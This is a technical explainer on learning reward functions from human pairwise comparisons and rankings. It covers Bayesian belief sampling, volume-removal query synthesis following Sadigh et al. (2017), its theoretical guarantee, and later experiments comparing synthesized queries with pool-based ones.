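Answers depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to every reward does not change them. A choice between two dangerous drives therefore cannot show that both are unacceptable. The constant can also differ between groups of options if no query compares options from different groups. *ResponseRank* notes that if people only compare poems with poems, their answers do not put poems on a common scale with anything else. Similarly, when both drives in a query are on a motorway, the answer does not show whether the person dislikes motorways.

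Shen and colleagues show more generally that comparisons provide no direct information about directions in weight space that are orthogonal to every feature difference. For example, if the options in a hundred questions differ only in speed and the gap, the answers will leave the weight on staying in lane as it was in the prior.

The answers also can't separate the length of w from the rationality coefficient β, because the formula contains only their product. For every possible query, weights of (0.6, 0.8) with β = 2 give the same probabilities as weights of (1.2, 1.6) with β = 1. Sadigh and colleagues therefore leave out β and keep w inside the *unit ball*, the set of vectors no longer than 1, with a flat prior over it. This does not affect the machine's planning, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which trajectory is best. For the same reason, they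 measure success by weight alignment, which compares only directions.

Within the ball, the length of the weight vector acts as the coefficient. The vectors (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) describe people with the same tastes, but the first person answers less reliably. Limiting the length therefore also limits how reliable the person can be, and how strict that limit is depends on the units of the features. Shen and colleagues use weights that add up to 1 and feature differences no larger than 1. Without a coefficient, their model could never give an answer a probability above 73%, so they estimate the coefficient together with the weights. They can do this because the weights have a fixed total.

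Fixing the scale works only if one coefficient holds for every question. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if the coefficient can differ from pair to pair, any set of rewards that puts each compared pair in the right order fits the choice probabilities perfectly. The answers then show which option in each pair has the higher reward, but not by how much. A learner that assumes a single coefficient can get even the order wrong. In the paper's example, people slightly prefer A to B and A to C, and prefer B to C about five times as strongly, measured in log-odds. This could happen if they looked closely only at B and C. The Bradley–Terry fit gives B the highest reward, although people choose A over B more often than not.

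Pairwise choices also cannot always separate two sets of tastes, but Fang and colleagues report a proof that, for two groups of people and at least five items, the choice probabilities for all pairs determine both sets of utilities except in special cases. Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, rely on a theorem that offers a similar guarantee for rankings, which for two groups requires rankings of six items. Both results assume an unlimited number of answers, and with a few dozen, rankings are still the safer choice.

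### Keeping the belief as a set of samples

The weights are continuous, so the learner can't list every candidate in a table. Even a grid with 100 values for each of five weights would have ten billion points. Instead, the learner keeps a set of weight vectors sampled in proportion to their probability. It can then estimate quantities such as the average weights or the chance of a given answer by averaging over the samples.

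The usual way to draw them is the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the space of weights:

1. Start at some w inside the ball.
2. Propose a small random step to a new vector, w′.
3. Multiply the prior at w′ by the probability of every answer so far under w′, and divide by the same product for w.
4. If this ratio is at least 1, move to w′. If it is smaller, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and otherwise stay.
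5. Record the current position and repeat from step 2.

After the answer A in the example, if the walk is at (0.8, 0.6) and the proposed step is to (0.6, 0.8), the ratio is 0.401 / 0.599, or 0.67, so the walk moves about two times out of three. It never steps outside the ball, because the prior is zero there. The algorithm needs only ratios, so the learner doesn't have to calculate the total in Bayes' rule, which is a difficult integral when the weights are continuous.

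With the logistic formula and a flat prior over the ball, the belief has a single peak, which makes it easier to sample. Sadigh and colleagues replaced the formula with a simpler function of similar shape to speed up sampling. When the answers come from people with different tastes, the belief can have several peaks, and a single walk may stay near one peak. Bıyık found that running several walks gave a more representative set of samples.

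Shen and colleagues used a more elaborate sampler, which follows the slope of the belief to take longer steps, and tested whether the resulting uncertainty was accurate. In simulations where the answers followed their model and prior exactly, intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. Even ten answers can therefore give an accurate estimate of uncertainty if the response model is right, but there is good evidence that real people's answers depart from the model.

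### When a network replaces the weighted sum

The response model needs only a reward for each option, so a neural network can supply the rewards in place of w · Φ. Let R_θ(ξ) be the output of a network with parameters θ. The probability of all the answers together is the product of their separate probabilities, and training looks for the θ that makes it largest. It is easier to work with a sum, so the usual procedure takes the logarithm and reverses the sign:

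loss(θ) = −Σ log [ 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_θ(preferred) − R_θ(rejected)))) ]

This is the *cross-entropy loss* used in classification, applied here to predicting which option the person picked. An answer adds 0.13 to the loss if the network gives the preferred drive a reward 2 higher than the other drive's, and 2.13 if it gives a reward 2 lower. The gradient of the loss with respect to the reward difference has a magnitude equal to the probability the network gave to the option the person did not choose. That is 0.12 in the first case and 0.88 in the second, so the answers the network predicts worst affect training most.

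Rankings work the same way, with the Plackett–Luce probability inside the logarithm. *HALO* (2025) uses this loss to train a reward for robot navigation on ranked actions, and *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) applies the Plackett–Luce model to clips ranked by a vision-language model instead of a person.

Without a prior or a unit ball, nothing fixes the scale of the rewards. Once a network orders every compared pair correctly, each doubling of all its rewards lowers the loss further. Fang and colleagues describe the same problem in the original Bradley–Terry setting, where the estimated utility of an item that wins all its comparisons grows without limit. A penalty on large values prevents this and has much the same effect as a prior.

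Training also produces only a point estimate of the parameters, as Bıyık notes. Two networks can fit every answer equally well and still assign different rewards to a drive that nobody has judged. A belief over weights would represent that difference as uncertainty, but a single trained network does not.

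## Choosing the next query by volume removal: the method of Sadigh et al. (2017)

Once the learner has a belief about the weights, it must decide which two drives to show next. Sadigh and colleagues proposed a rule usually called *maximum volume removal*. Every answer lowers the belief in some weights, and so lowers the total belief over all weights, which is called the *volume*. For each question, the learner considers the answer that would remove less volume, and it asks the question for which that amount is largest.

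To measure volume, the learner leaves out the last step of Bayes' rule, the division that makes the beliefs add up to 1 again. Without it, their sum shrinks with every answer, and the amount by which it shrinks is the volume removed. Bıyık writes this as the belief before the answer minus the unnormalized belief after it, added up over all weights:

volume removed = ∫ [p(w) − p(w) · f_φ(w)] dw = E[1 − f_φ(w)]

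Here p(w) is the current belief, φ is the difference in features between drive A and drive B, and f_φ(w) is the factor by which answer A multiplies the belief at w. E is the average over the current belief. If the factor is 1 for every plausible w, the answer removes nothing.

### The algorithm

The designer supplies the features, a model of how the cars move, the length of a clip and the number of questions. The learner then does the following:

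1. Start with a uniform belief over the unit ball.
2. Draw M samples of the weights, w₁ to w_M, from the current belief with a Metropolis walk.
3. Search for a scenario (the starting state and the other car's actions) and two drives that maximize the volume removed.
4. Show the person both drives. Record I = +1 if they pick A and I = −1 if they pick B.
5. Compute φ = Φ(A) − Φ(B).
6. Multiply the belief at every w by min(1, exp(I w · φ)).
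7. Go back to step 2, unless the questions have run out.

Step 6 only requires the learner to store φ and I, because the Metropolis walk evaluates the belief only at the points it visits.

Step 6 of the printed pseudocode mistakenly puts I in front of the exponential instead of inside it, which would make the belief negative whenever the person picked B. The formula in the accompanying text has I in the right place.

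The algorithm returns the whole belief, and Sadigh and colleagues use its average when the car has to plan.

### The objective

In step 3, the learner solves this problem:

maximize over φ: min { E[1 − f_φ(w)], E[1 − f_−φ(w)] }, where φ ∈ F

The first term is the volume removed if the person picks A. The second is the volume removed if they pick B, since swapping the drives reverses the sign of φ. The learner scores a question by the smaller of the two, so either answer removes at least that much. F is the set of feature differences that two real drives in the same scenario can produce.

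With the logistic response model, f_φ(w) is the probability that a person with weights w picks A, so 1 − f_φ(w) is the probability that they pick B. The volume that answer A removes is the average of 1 − f_φ(w) over the belief, which is the learner's predicted probability of B. A less probable answer therefore removes more volume. If the learner gives A a probability of 90%, then A removes 10% of the volume, B removes 90%, and the question scores 0.1, the smaller of the two. The highest possible score is 0.5, for a question whose two answers are equally probable under the belief.

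With two options, maximizing the expected volume removed selects the same question as maximizing the worst case. If the learner gives A a probability of p, the expected volume removed is p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p, or 2p(1 − p). This rises as p approaches 0.5, from 0.18 at p = 0.9 to 0.5 at p = 0.5, so it ranks questions in the same order as the worst case. Bıyık proves the equivalence and uses the expected version for queries with more than two options, where it is highest when every answer is equally likely.

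### The simplified update

Step 6 uses a simpler function than the logistic formula because the learner has to repeat the sampling in step 2 before every question.

The belief is easy to sample because it is *log-concave*, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards, so it has a single peak, which may be flat on top. The uniform prior and every logistic factor are log-concave. Multiplying them adds their logarithms, and a sum of concave functions is concave, so the belief stays log-concave however many answers come in. Algorithms exist that can sample such distributions in time that grows only polynomially with the number of weights.

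The peak of the belief is a good starting point for the walk. With logistic factors, finding the peak means solving an optimization problem before each question. The simplified factor, min(1, exp(I w · φ)), makes this unnecessary. It is also log-concave, since its logarithm is the smaller of 0 and I w · φ. It never exceeds 1, and it equals 1 at w = 0 for every question and answer, so the zero vector is always at the peak and the walk can always start there.

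The two factors compare as follows. A positive value of I w · φ means that the weights agree with the answer.

| I w · φ | Logistic factor | Simplified factor |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.135 |
| −0.4 | 0.401 | 0.670 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.599 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1 |

The two updates nearly coincide for weights that strongly contradict the answer. The weights for which the two drives tie form a plane through the centre of the ball. The simplified update leaves the probability density unchanged in the half that agrees with the person's answer and reduces it in the other half, with larger reductions further from the plane. Unlike the simplified update, the logistic update also treats weights within the agreeing half differently from one another.

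In the four-candidate example, the person answered A to a query with φ = (2, −2). The logistic update gave the speed-only weights (1, 0) a probability of 0.44 and the weights (0.8, 0.6) 0.30. The simplified update gives both 0.36, because both agree with the answer. If the person then answers B to the same query, the simplified update gives the two balanced candidates 0.42 each, versus 0.35 under the logistic update. Contradictory answers are therefore stronger evidence under the simplified update that the person finds the drives nearly equal.

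The simplified factors aren't probabilities, since the factors for the two answers add up to 2 when a person finds the drives exactly equal. The peak at zero is also an artefact of the simplification. Weights of zero describe somebody with no preferences, so the most probable weights are useless as an estimate and the learner has to use the average. The simplification also changes which questions the learner chooses.

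### Building the two drives

Earlier methods of active preference learning mostly picked the next query from a fixed or sampled set. Sadigh and colleagues doubted that a set of any practical size could cover the space of possible driving trajectories, which is continuous and has many dimensions. Their learner instead generates each query from scratch, an approach known as *query synthesis*.

Only φ appears in the objective, but the learner searches over starting states and actions and uses the model of the cars' motion to compute the resulting drives. It doesn't choose φ directly because most feature differences can't come from any pair of drives the car could make. For example, a car following another in the same lane can't drive much faster throughout one clip than in the other and also keep a wider gap. For a realistic system, no one can write down the set F of possible differences. When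 the learner searches over actions instead, the car could make both drives as long as the actions stay within its limits, and both drives take place in the same scenario.

This makes the search much larger. Suppose position, heading and speed describe each car, and a driver controls steering and acceleration. The starting state of two cars then takes 8 numbers. A sequence of actions over five time steps, the horizon Sadigh and colleagues used, takes 10, and a query contains three sequences, one for the other car and one for each drive. The learner therefore has to choose 38 numbers to set the five in φ.

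A search in 38 dimensions needs to know which way is up. The belief has no simple formula, so the learner can't differentiate the average E[1 − f_φ(w)] directly. It replaces the average over the belief with an average over its samples:

E[1 − f_φ(w)] ≈ (1/M) Σᵢ (1 − f_φ(wᵢ))

The samples come from the current belief, which doesn't depend on the next question, so they stay fixed during the search. What remains is an ordinary formula in φ. With the simplified factor, its gradient is

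−(1/M) Σ wᵢ exp(wᵢ · φ), summed over the samples with wᵢ · φ < 0

Only samples that would favour drive B appear in this sum, because answer A removes nothing from the others. Samples near a tie between the two drives contribute most, because the exponential is small for those that strongly favour B.

If the model of motion and the features are differentiable, the learner can use the chain rule to compute how each of the 38 numbers affects the score. For example, a little more steering at the second time step changes the car's later positions, which change the features, which change φ and so the score. At each point, the learner follows the gradient of whichever of the two terms is smaller. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, note that the problem can be solved with a *quasi-Newton method*, which uses the gradient to climb and estimates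 the curvature from how the gradient changes between steps.

The objective is not concave in the actions, so the search may stop at a local optimum, where no small change would improve the question but a quite different one would score higher. Continuous search also tended to return nearly the same question repeatedly, which was a problem for Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) because they wanted several questions at a time. They instead scored 500,000 sampled pairs of drives, using 1,000 samples of the weights.

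### Scoring queries by hand

The four candidates from the earlier example, again equally likely at the start, are enough to show what the simplified update rewards.

| φ (speed, gap) | Removed by A | Removed by B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 0) | 0 | 0.59 | 0 |
| (2, −2) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (20, −20) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

For the third row, the values of w · φ are 2, −2, −0.4 and 0.4. If the person picks A, the factors are 1, 0.135, 0.670 and 1. They average 0.70, so A removes 0.30. The example is symmetrical, so B removes the same amount.

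In the first row, the drives have the same features, so every factor is 1 and neither answer removes any volume. In the second row, drive A is faster and the gaps are equal. None of the four candidates would favour B, so answering A removes nothing. Answering B would remove more than half the volume, but that answer is unlikely. The objective takes the minimum over the two answers, so the question scores 0.

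The fourth query poses the same trade-off as the third, but with differences ten times as large. Under the two candidates that favour the gap, the person would almost never pick A, and under the other two, they would almost never pick B, so either answer nearly rules out half the candidates. Under the logistic model, an answer to the fourth query lowers the learner's uncertainty by 0.94 bits on average, compared with 0.25 bits for the third.

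The simplified update therefore favors queries with an even split between the answers and a large difference between the drives. Without a constraint, the learner would always choose larger differences. One unit in this example is a typical amount of variation, so no real pair of drives differs by 20 units, and the constraint φ ∈ F keeps the differences well below that.

Before the first answer, the learner's uniform belief is the same in every direction, so a query's score depends only on the length of φ. The learner therefore first asks about the pair of drives whose features differ most, among those it can find. The size of this difference depends on the features' units, so measuring speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second may change the first question.

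The logistic formula does not give higher scores to large differences in this way. It would give the first, third and fourth queries the maximum score of 0.5, even though the drives in the first are indistinguishable. Bıyık and colleagues examined this failure in 2019.

### The guarantee

The learner chooses each question as if it were the last. Planning ahead might work better, because a weaker question now can set up stronger ones later. But a full plan for ten questions must specify what to ask after every possible sequence of answers, which means up to 1,023 questions. Finding the best plan is NP-hard in general, as Bıyık notes, so no one knows an efficient way to do it.

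Sadigh and colleagues prove that choosing one question at a time can't fall too far behind. Let V*(k) be the volume that the best adaptive plan removes with k questions, on average. After l questions, their method removes at least

(1 − e^(−l/k)) · V*(k)

With l = k ln(1/ε) questions chosen one at a time, the method is guaranteed to remove at least 1 − ε of the volume that the best plan removes with k questions. For example, if the best plan uses 10 questions, the method needs about 23 to guarantee 90% of the volume that plan removes, and about 46 to guarantee 99%. With only 10 questions, it is guaranteed to remove about 63%.

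The proof relies on a property that *Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) defines for any task in which each choice can depend on what earlier choices revealed. An objective is *adaptive submodular* if the expected gain from a given choice never rises as observations accumulate. It is *adaptive monotone* if the expected gain is never negative.

Volume removal satisfies both conditions, most obviously when people never make mistakes. Let a be the volume of the remaining weights that would answer A to some question, and b the volume of those that would answer B. The person answers A with probability a/(a + b), which removes b, and B with probability b/(a + b), which removes a. The expected volume removed is

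2ab / (a + b)

The expected volume removed falls whenever a or b falls, and other answers can only make a and b smaller, because eliminated weights never come back. Suppose a question would split the full volume into 0.5 and 0.5. Asking it now removes 0.5 on average. If the learner waits until other answers have reduced the two parts to 0.3 and 0.1, the same question removes only 0.15 on average.

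The bound follows from this. Suppose the learner has asked some questions and is still short of V*(k) by G. If it now carried out the whole of the best plan, it would gain at least G from k questions, so at least one of them must add G/k or more on average. Because gains only diminish, that question would add at least as much if the learner asked it immediately, and the method picks the best question available. Each question therefore closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap. With k = 10, at most 0.9²³ of the original gap, or about 9%, is left after 23 questions. The exponential in the theorem is a slightly looser form of this bound.

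### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem assumes that the person answers exactly as the logistic model predicts and that the learner updates its belief with the logistic formula. It does not account for errors from using samples or from stopping at a local optimum. The algorithm, however, uses the simplified update, and Bıyık and Sadigh, who build on the theorem, list the resulting error among those they ignore. Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make a strict claim about the algorithm as it runs.

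Noisy answers also need care, because Golovin and Krause's framework assumes that the truth fixes the outcome of every choice, whereas a person with fixed weights may pick A on one occasion and B on another. Javdani, Klingensmith and colleagues (2012) met the same difficulty in *Efficient Touch Based Localization through Submodularity*, when they chose which touches a robot hand with an unreliable sensor should make to locate an object. They describe the standard remedy of treating each combination of a truth and a possible set of errors as a separate noiseless hypothesis. Sadigh and colleagues don't spell out this step in their proof, but it works with the logistic formula. A candidate that picks A with probability 0.881 contributes 88.1% of its volume to a and the rest to b, and the argument about diminishing gains still holds. The argument does not hold in this form with the simplified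 update, because the two shares add up to more than the whole.

Some of the other gaps are less serious than they look. Golovin and Krause also cover a learner that always finds a question at least 1/α as good as the best one. It needs α times as many questions for the same guarantee. If the local search always finds a question at least half as good as the best, the 23 questions become 46. But nobody can check how good a local optimum is without knowing the global one. A somewhat wrong prior has a similar effect. If the assumed prior is everywhere between half and twice the true one, α is at most 4, and the 23 questions become at most 92.

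The bound is also loose. The best plan can at most halve the volume with each question, which leaves about 0.1% after ten. The guarantee for 23 questions allows roughly 10% to remain, while four questions that each halved the volume would leave less. The bound therefore rules out very poor performance but gives little indication of how many questions the method needs in practice. It also compares the method only with other ways of choosing from the same set F, so if no available pair of drives reveals much about the person, even the best plan makes little progress.

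The most important limitation is that the theorem bounds the volume removed, not the error in the reward. The paper's abstract describes it as a bound on the number of iterations "required to converge", which overstates the result. Under the logistic formula, the remaining volume is the probability the learner would have assigned, before the first question, to the exact series of answers it received. Any long series of answers is improbable, so the volume can shrink greatly even when the answers reveal little. In the worked example, the two contradictory answers removed 83% of the volume but reduced the uncertainty about the four candidates only from 2 bits to 1.89.

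Even when the answers narrow the belief, the remaining volume can be small but long and thin. After a hundred questions about only speed and the gap, the volume would be tiny, but the average weights could still be badly wrong about staying in lane.

Golovin and Krause bound the number of questions needed to identify the true hypothesis, but only when the list of hypotheses is finite and the answers contain no errors. With 1,024 equally likely hypotheses, choosing one question at a time takes on average at most about 63 times as many questions as the best plan. This factor grows with the number of hypotheses, so the result gives no bound for weights that can take any value in a ball.

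The accuracy of the weights is not the right measure either, because what matters is how the car drives. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) points out that simple distances between the parameters of two reward functions are a poor guide to how differently the functions behave. Two very different sets of weights can rank every available drive in the same order. A question that separates them then removes volume without changing how the car drives.

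## What the 2017 experiments found, and whether queries should be synthesized

The guarantee bounds the volume removed, so only experiments could show how well the method recovers a person's reward. Sadigh and colleagues ran one experiment in simulation, where they knew the true weights, and then a small study with people.

### The driving simulation

Each query showed two drives, each five time steps long, on a road with one other car. The reward had five features: closeness to the edges of the road, keeping to the lane, the difference between the car's speed and the speed limit, heading along the road, and closeness to the other car. Some of these are nonlinear functions of measurements. The first is proportional to exp(−c·d²), where d is the distance to the edge and c is a constant, so it is large only when the car is about to leave the road.

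The respondent was a program that knew the true weights and used them to compare the drives. Sadigh and colleagues measured progress by weight alignment, the cosine of the angle to the true weights, averaged over the current belief:

m = E[ (w · w_true) / (|w| |w_true|) ]

Alignment starts at 0 because a uniform belief over the ball points away from the true direction as much as towards it. It reaches 1 only when all of the belief's probability lies in the true direction.

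In the earlier four-candidate example, suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8). Alignment is 0.84 before the first question, since all four candidates point roughly the same way. It falls to 0.80 if the person answers A, which goes against their real preference, and rises to 0.89 if they answer B.

The researchers compared their algorithm with two others. The non-active baseline picked a scenario at random, drew two weight vectors from the current belief and planned the best drive for each. Completely random drives would have been too easy to beat, so this baseline used earlier answers, but without checking whether a query would be informative. The non-synthesis baseline chose its queries actively, but from a sampled set instead of building new ones.

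The full method reached significantly higher alignment than both the non-active baseline (t(1999) = 122.4) and the discrete-set method (t(1999) = 35.4; paired t-tests, p < .0001 for both).

These figures need some care. The 1,999 degrees of freedom imply 2,000 pairs of measurements, a lot for an experiment of this kind. Sadigh and colleagues show the learned weights after 200 questions, so the 2,000 pairs may well be ten runs of 200 questions, with a measurement after each question. If so, the pairs are far from independent, because the belief after question 51 includes everything the learner knew after question 50, and a run that starts well tends to stay ahead.

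Dividing each t-value by the square root of 2,000 gives the average difference in standard deviations, which is 2.7 for choosing actively and 0.8 for synthesis. With ten independent runs, differences of that size would give t-values of about 8.7 and 2.5. The evidence for choosing questions actively would still be very strong, but the p-value for synthesis would be about 0.03. These estimates are rough, because averages over whole runs may vary more or less than single measurements. The t-values also don't measure how many fewer questions a person would have to answer.

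### When the queries did not have to be drives

In a further test, the algorithms directly chose the five numbers in φ, the difference in features, without having to produce drives. All of them did better overall than when they had to generate real queries, and active choice still helped. But synthesis no longer had any advantage over choosing from a discrete set.

Sadigh and colleagues attribute this to the number of dimensions. With five numbers to choose, 1,024 points can include every combination of four values for each. A real query between two cars has 38 numbers, and two values for each would make 275 billion combinations. A discrete search also can't get stuck at a local optimum.

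The explanation is plausible, but a pool of real queries needs only to contain useful feature differences, not to cover all 38 dimensions, because the score depends only on φ. If the pool comes from random steering and braking, most drives will be aimless, and few pairs will pose a sharp trade-off between, say, speed and clearance. A pool of better drives might contain many such pairs. So synthesis helped in the main experiment because good queries were hard to find by sampling. The control gives no evidence that continuous optimization is better at selecting a good query that is already available.

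### Ten questions for each person

The usability study tested whether people could use the method to find a reasonable reward function. It did not compare the method with other methods. The learner began with a reference belief about the weights instead of a uniform one, and each person answered ten questions.

Nobody knew the participants' true weights, so weight alignment could not be computed. Instead, the participants used a seven-point scale to rate trajectories planned with their learned weights, with a slightly altered version of those weights, and with a strongly altered version. The strongly altered version was included to check that people could tell good driving from bad. The slightly altered version was a harder test because it checked whether any small change would make the driving worse.

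People preferred the trajectories from the learned weights. However, most participants ended up with very similar weights, and Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge that the study does not show people can use the method to personalize a car. They attribute this to the limited features and the simulator.

The starting belief could also be responsible. If it was already narrow, ten choices between two options may not have moved it far. In that case the ratings would mostly show that the reference weights produce sensible driving. A better test would have had people rate driving based on the starting weights, or on another participant's weights, without knowing which was which.

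The experiments raised the questions of whether the learner should choose its queries, whether it should build them from scratch, and whether people can answer them. The evidence that the learner should choose was already strong. The simulation could not test whether people can answer the queries, because it used a program that could always identify the preferred drive. Bıyık and colleagues later criticized existing methods for considering only the learner's uncertainty and not how easy a query is for the person to answer. The case for building queries from scratch was the least settled, and soon some researchers built them while others did not.

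### Informative but unrealistic

In 2018, Bıyık and Sadigh went back to drawing queries from a sampled pool. In 2019, other researchers gave up continuous synthesis because of what the queries looked like.

In *Learning an Urban Air Mobility Encounter Model from Expert Preferences*, Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer (2019) set out to build a statistical model of how air taxis would fly, for testing collision-avoidance systems. An earlier model for manned aircraft drew on nine months of radar data and almost 400,000 encounters. Air taxis were not yet flying, so no such data existed, and the researchers instead asked an expert which of two simulated behaviours looked more realistic.

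Volume removal selects informative queries without checking whether they are realistic. It can ask an expert to compare two air taxi flights that never land, which wastes the expert's time. An air taxi near the ground is there to land or take off, but Katz and colleagues found it hard to build this knowledge into an optimization over the aircraft's controls. They therefore fixed a large reward for landing and a small penalty for flying backwards, and learned three weights from the expert's answers: the penalties for jerk, for acceleration and for speed near the ground.

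Their learner draws candidate weights from the belief, selects two, and computes the best policy for each. It plots several landings under each policy from the same starting states. The expert compares whole policies because the aim is a model that behaves realistically in many situations. Each policy is the best behaviour for some plausible reward, so the aircraft lands in every plot.

Katz and colleagues select queries by comparing weights, which avoids computing a policy for every candidate. They evaluated two selection rules. The first favours pairs of weight vectors that are both probable and far apart. The second favours pairs for which the boundary halfway between the two vectors passes near the centre of the belief and leaves about half the samples on each side. The second rule resembles volume removal, but it assumes that an expert who prefers a policy has weights closer to the ones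 that produced it. This assumption may not hold, because weights that are far apart can produce nearly the same landing.

This approach generated realistic landings after only a few minutes of an expert's time. But both rules choose among sampled weights, so the study does not measure what was lost by giving up continuous synthesis. The loss was probably small, since there were only three unknown weights.

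*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) makes the same criticism about driving, where queries that maximize information may not resemble anything a driver would do. Continuous search also took extra computation, since the paper's learner ran it ten times from random starting points for each query and kept the best result to avoid poor local optima.

Another remedy is to keep the search but penalize implausible behaviour. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) uses a generative model, which estimates how probable a trajectory is, and searches for the trajectory τ that maximizes

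J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Here J is the value of the query to the learner and p(τ) is the probability of τ under the generative model. With λ = 0, the synthesized queries can be incomprehensible to the person and unlike anything the machine will encounter in use. With a large λ, the search stays close to ordinary behaviour and misses the unusual cases that make synthesis worthwhile. In this method, people label individual states instead of comparing trajectories, but the same trade-off applies to comparisons.

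### Synthesis against a pool

Two papers from May 2026 compare synthesizing queries with selecting them from a pool. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) makes the more direct comparison because it values both kinds of query by the same measure, the information an answer is expected to give about the person.

They describe a person by an ideal point instead of a list of weights. Each item is a point in the same space, and the person prefers whichever item is closer to their ideal. If the belief about the ideal point is a normal distribution, the best query has a simple form:

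- The midpoint between the two items is the mean of the belief, which makes the answers equally likely.
- The line joining the items runs in the direction in which the belief is most uncertain.
- The distance between them is moderate, and a search over a single number finds it.

The learner avoids the high-dimensional search of the 2017 method and most of the problems with local optima that come with it, but only because any two points in the space are a valid query. If the queries compared drives, the learner would still have to find two trajectories with the required features.

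Nadagouda and colleagues ran five simulated trials of 100 queries in four dimensions. Synthesized queries located the ideal point more accurately than the best of the 124,750 pairs from a pool of 500 items. This seems to conflict with the 2017 control, where synthesizing queries was no better than selecting them from a discrete set once the learner could choose feature differences freely.

The response model probably accounts for much of the difference. Its errors grow in proportion to an item's squared distance from the ideal point. In one dimension, with the ideal at 0, a person under this model can tell items at 0.01 and 0.02 apart as reliably as items at 1 and 2. As the belief narrows, the algorithm can keep generating closer pairs without losing reliability, while a fixed pool eventually has no pairs that are close enough. Real people would start guessing at some point. Nadagouda and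 colleagues designed the model to avoid pairs that are too similar to judge, but it measures similarity only relative to the distance from the ideal.

Their test on a simulated wheeled robot does not have this weakness. The learner tuned three settings that determine how the robot corrects its course, and a program compared the resulting paths by how far they strayed from the target. The program's answers were nearly random when two paths were about equally good. Synthesis still gave the best results in every experiment, though choosing from the pool came close in some. Any combination of the three settings is a valid option, which again makes synthesis easier than it is for separate drives.

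Often the learner can't create new items and has to choose from an existing pool. In the same paper's method for those cases, the learner works out the ideal imaginary pair, selects a share of the real pairs that resemble it, and computes the expected information only for those. With simulated items in ten dimensions, this matched a full search of the pool and took less time. It also came close to a full search on recorded human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, for three people who had each judged between 837 and 1,874 pairs. The method saves computing time, but the person answers about as many questions either way.

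*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues, 2026) reports results less favourable to synthesis. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again. The task was to bring three masses joined by springs to rest. Instead of a person, a formula selected the trajectory that settled sooner or, in a tie, the one with the smaller peak force.

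The learner started with 20 labelled pairs and chose 20 more. One version chose them from a pool of 280, scoring each pair by the learner's uncertainty about the answer multiplied by a measure of diversity. Uncertainty alone would favour pairs of nearly identical trajectories, so the diversity measure adds the distance between the two trajectories to the pair's distance from those already labelled. The other version built each query by running the latest learned controller and a randomly chosen earlier one from the same starting state, which was chosen to be unlike those already used.

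Both versions beat random selection with the same 40 labels. El Hasnaouy and colleagues also compared them with a controller trained on the starting pairs and the whole pool, 300 labels in all, from 200 starting states:

| Controller | Labels | Average settling time (steps) | Longest settling time (steps) | Preferred to the 300-label controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 300 | 8.86 | 17 | – |
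| Chosen from the pool | 40 | 8.48 | 13 | 101 of 200 |
| Newly built queries | 40 | 9.55 | 19 | 98 of 200 |

The pool did better on settling time, the main criterion, although the totals in the last column are nearly equal. Of the 98 wins for synthesized queries, 61 were ties on settling time decided by the smaller force, compared with 35 of the pool's 101. The researchers note that their synthesis has nothing to make it explore and can get stuck on one solution. It also creates new trajectories without optimizing them to be informative, so its weaker result is not evidence against the 2017 approach.

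The experiment also used more feedback than the 40 labels. After each new answer, the researchers trained two controllers and kept the one with the shorter worst-case settling time in ten test runs. They acknowledge that a real person would have had to make that choice too.

### Designing the environment

A query can also be uninformative because of its environment. If a delivery robot's possible routes include grass and asphalt but no gravel, no pair of routes will reveal how much the person minds gravel. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner change the environment, for example by replacing grass with gravel in the simulator.

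The 2017 method already chose the starting state and the other car's actions, in the same search as the two drives. CRED splits the job into two searches, one inside the other:

1. Propose an environment.
2. Draw sets of weights from the belief and keep a few that point in very different directions.
3. Plan the best trajectory for each set in that environment.
4. Score every pair of these trajectories by the information its answer is expected to give, and keep the best pair.
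5. Use the score to decide which environment to try next, and repeat.

The choice in step 5 uses *Bayesian optimization*, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and tries environments whose predicted scores are promising or uncertain. This suits the problem because the score usually has no gradient with respect to the environment.

Steps 2 and 3 closely resemble the non-active baseline of 2017, which also planned the best drive for weights drawn from the belief, but CRED adds selection, which the baseline lacked. It combines synthesis with a pool by building a few purposeful trajectories and then searching among them. This is a sensible response to the 2017 control because it makes useful feature differences easier to reach without a gradient search over every action.

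Tung and colleagues tested CRED with ten simulated users on three tasks: landing a spacecraft, where the learner could change the wind; carrying coffee across a cluttered table, where it could change the positions of the objects; and delivering food through a street network, where it could change the road surfaces. They measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED's final correlations were 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906, higher than those from a pool of random trajectories and those of a learner that planned with its average weights and added random exploration. Removing either the choice of environment or the use of several sets of weights lowered the final accuracy or slowed learning on every task.

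The CRED experiments did not include the 2017 search as a comparison. The CRED paper raises a fair concern that direct optimization often ends at a local maximum, but its results do not show whether CRED needs fewer questions than a direct search restarted several times. CRED also requires a lot of computation, because it has to plan several trajectories in every environment it considers.

In a user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The pool in this study contained random trajectories in randomly chosen environments. The medians were:

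| Measure | CRED | Random pool | Average weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the assigned reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the assigned reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

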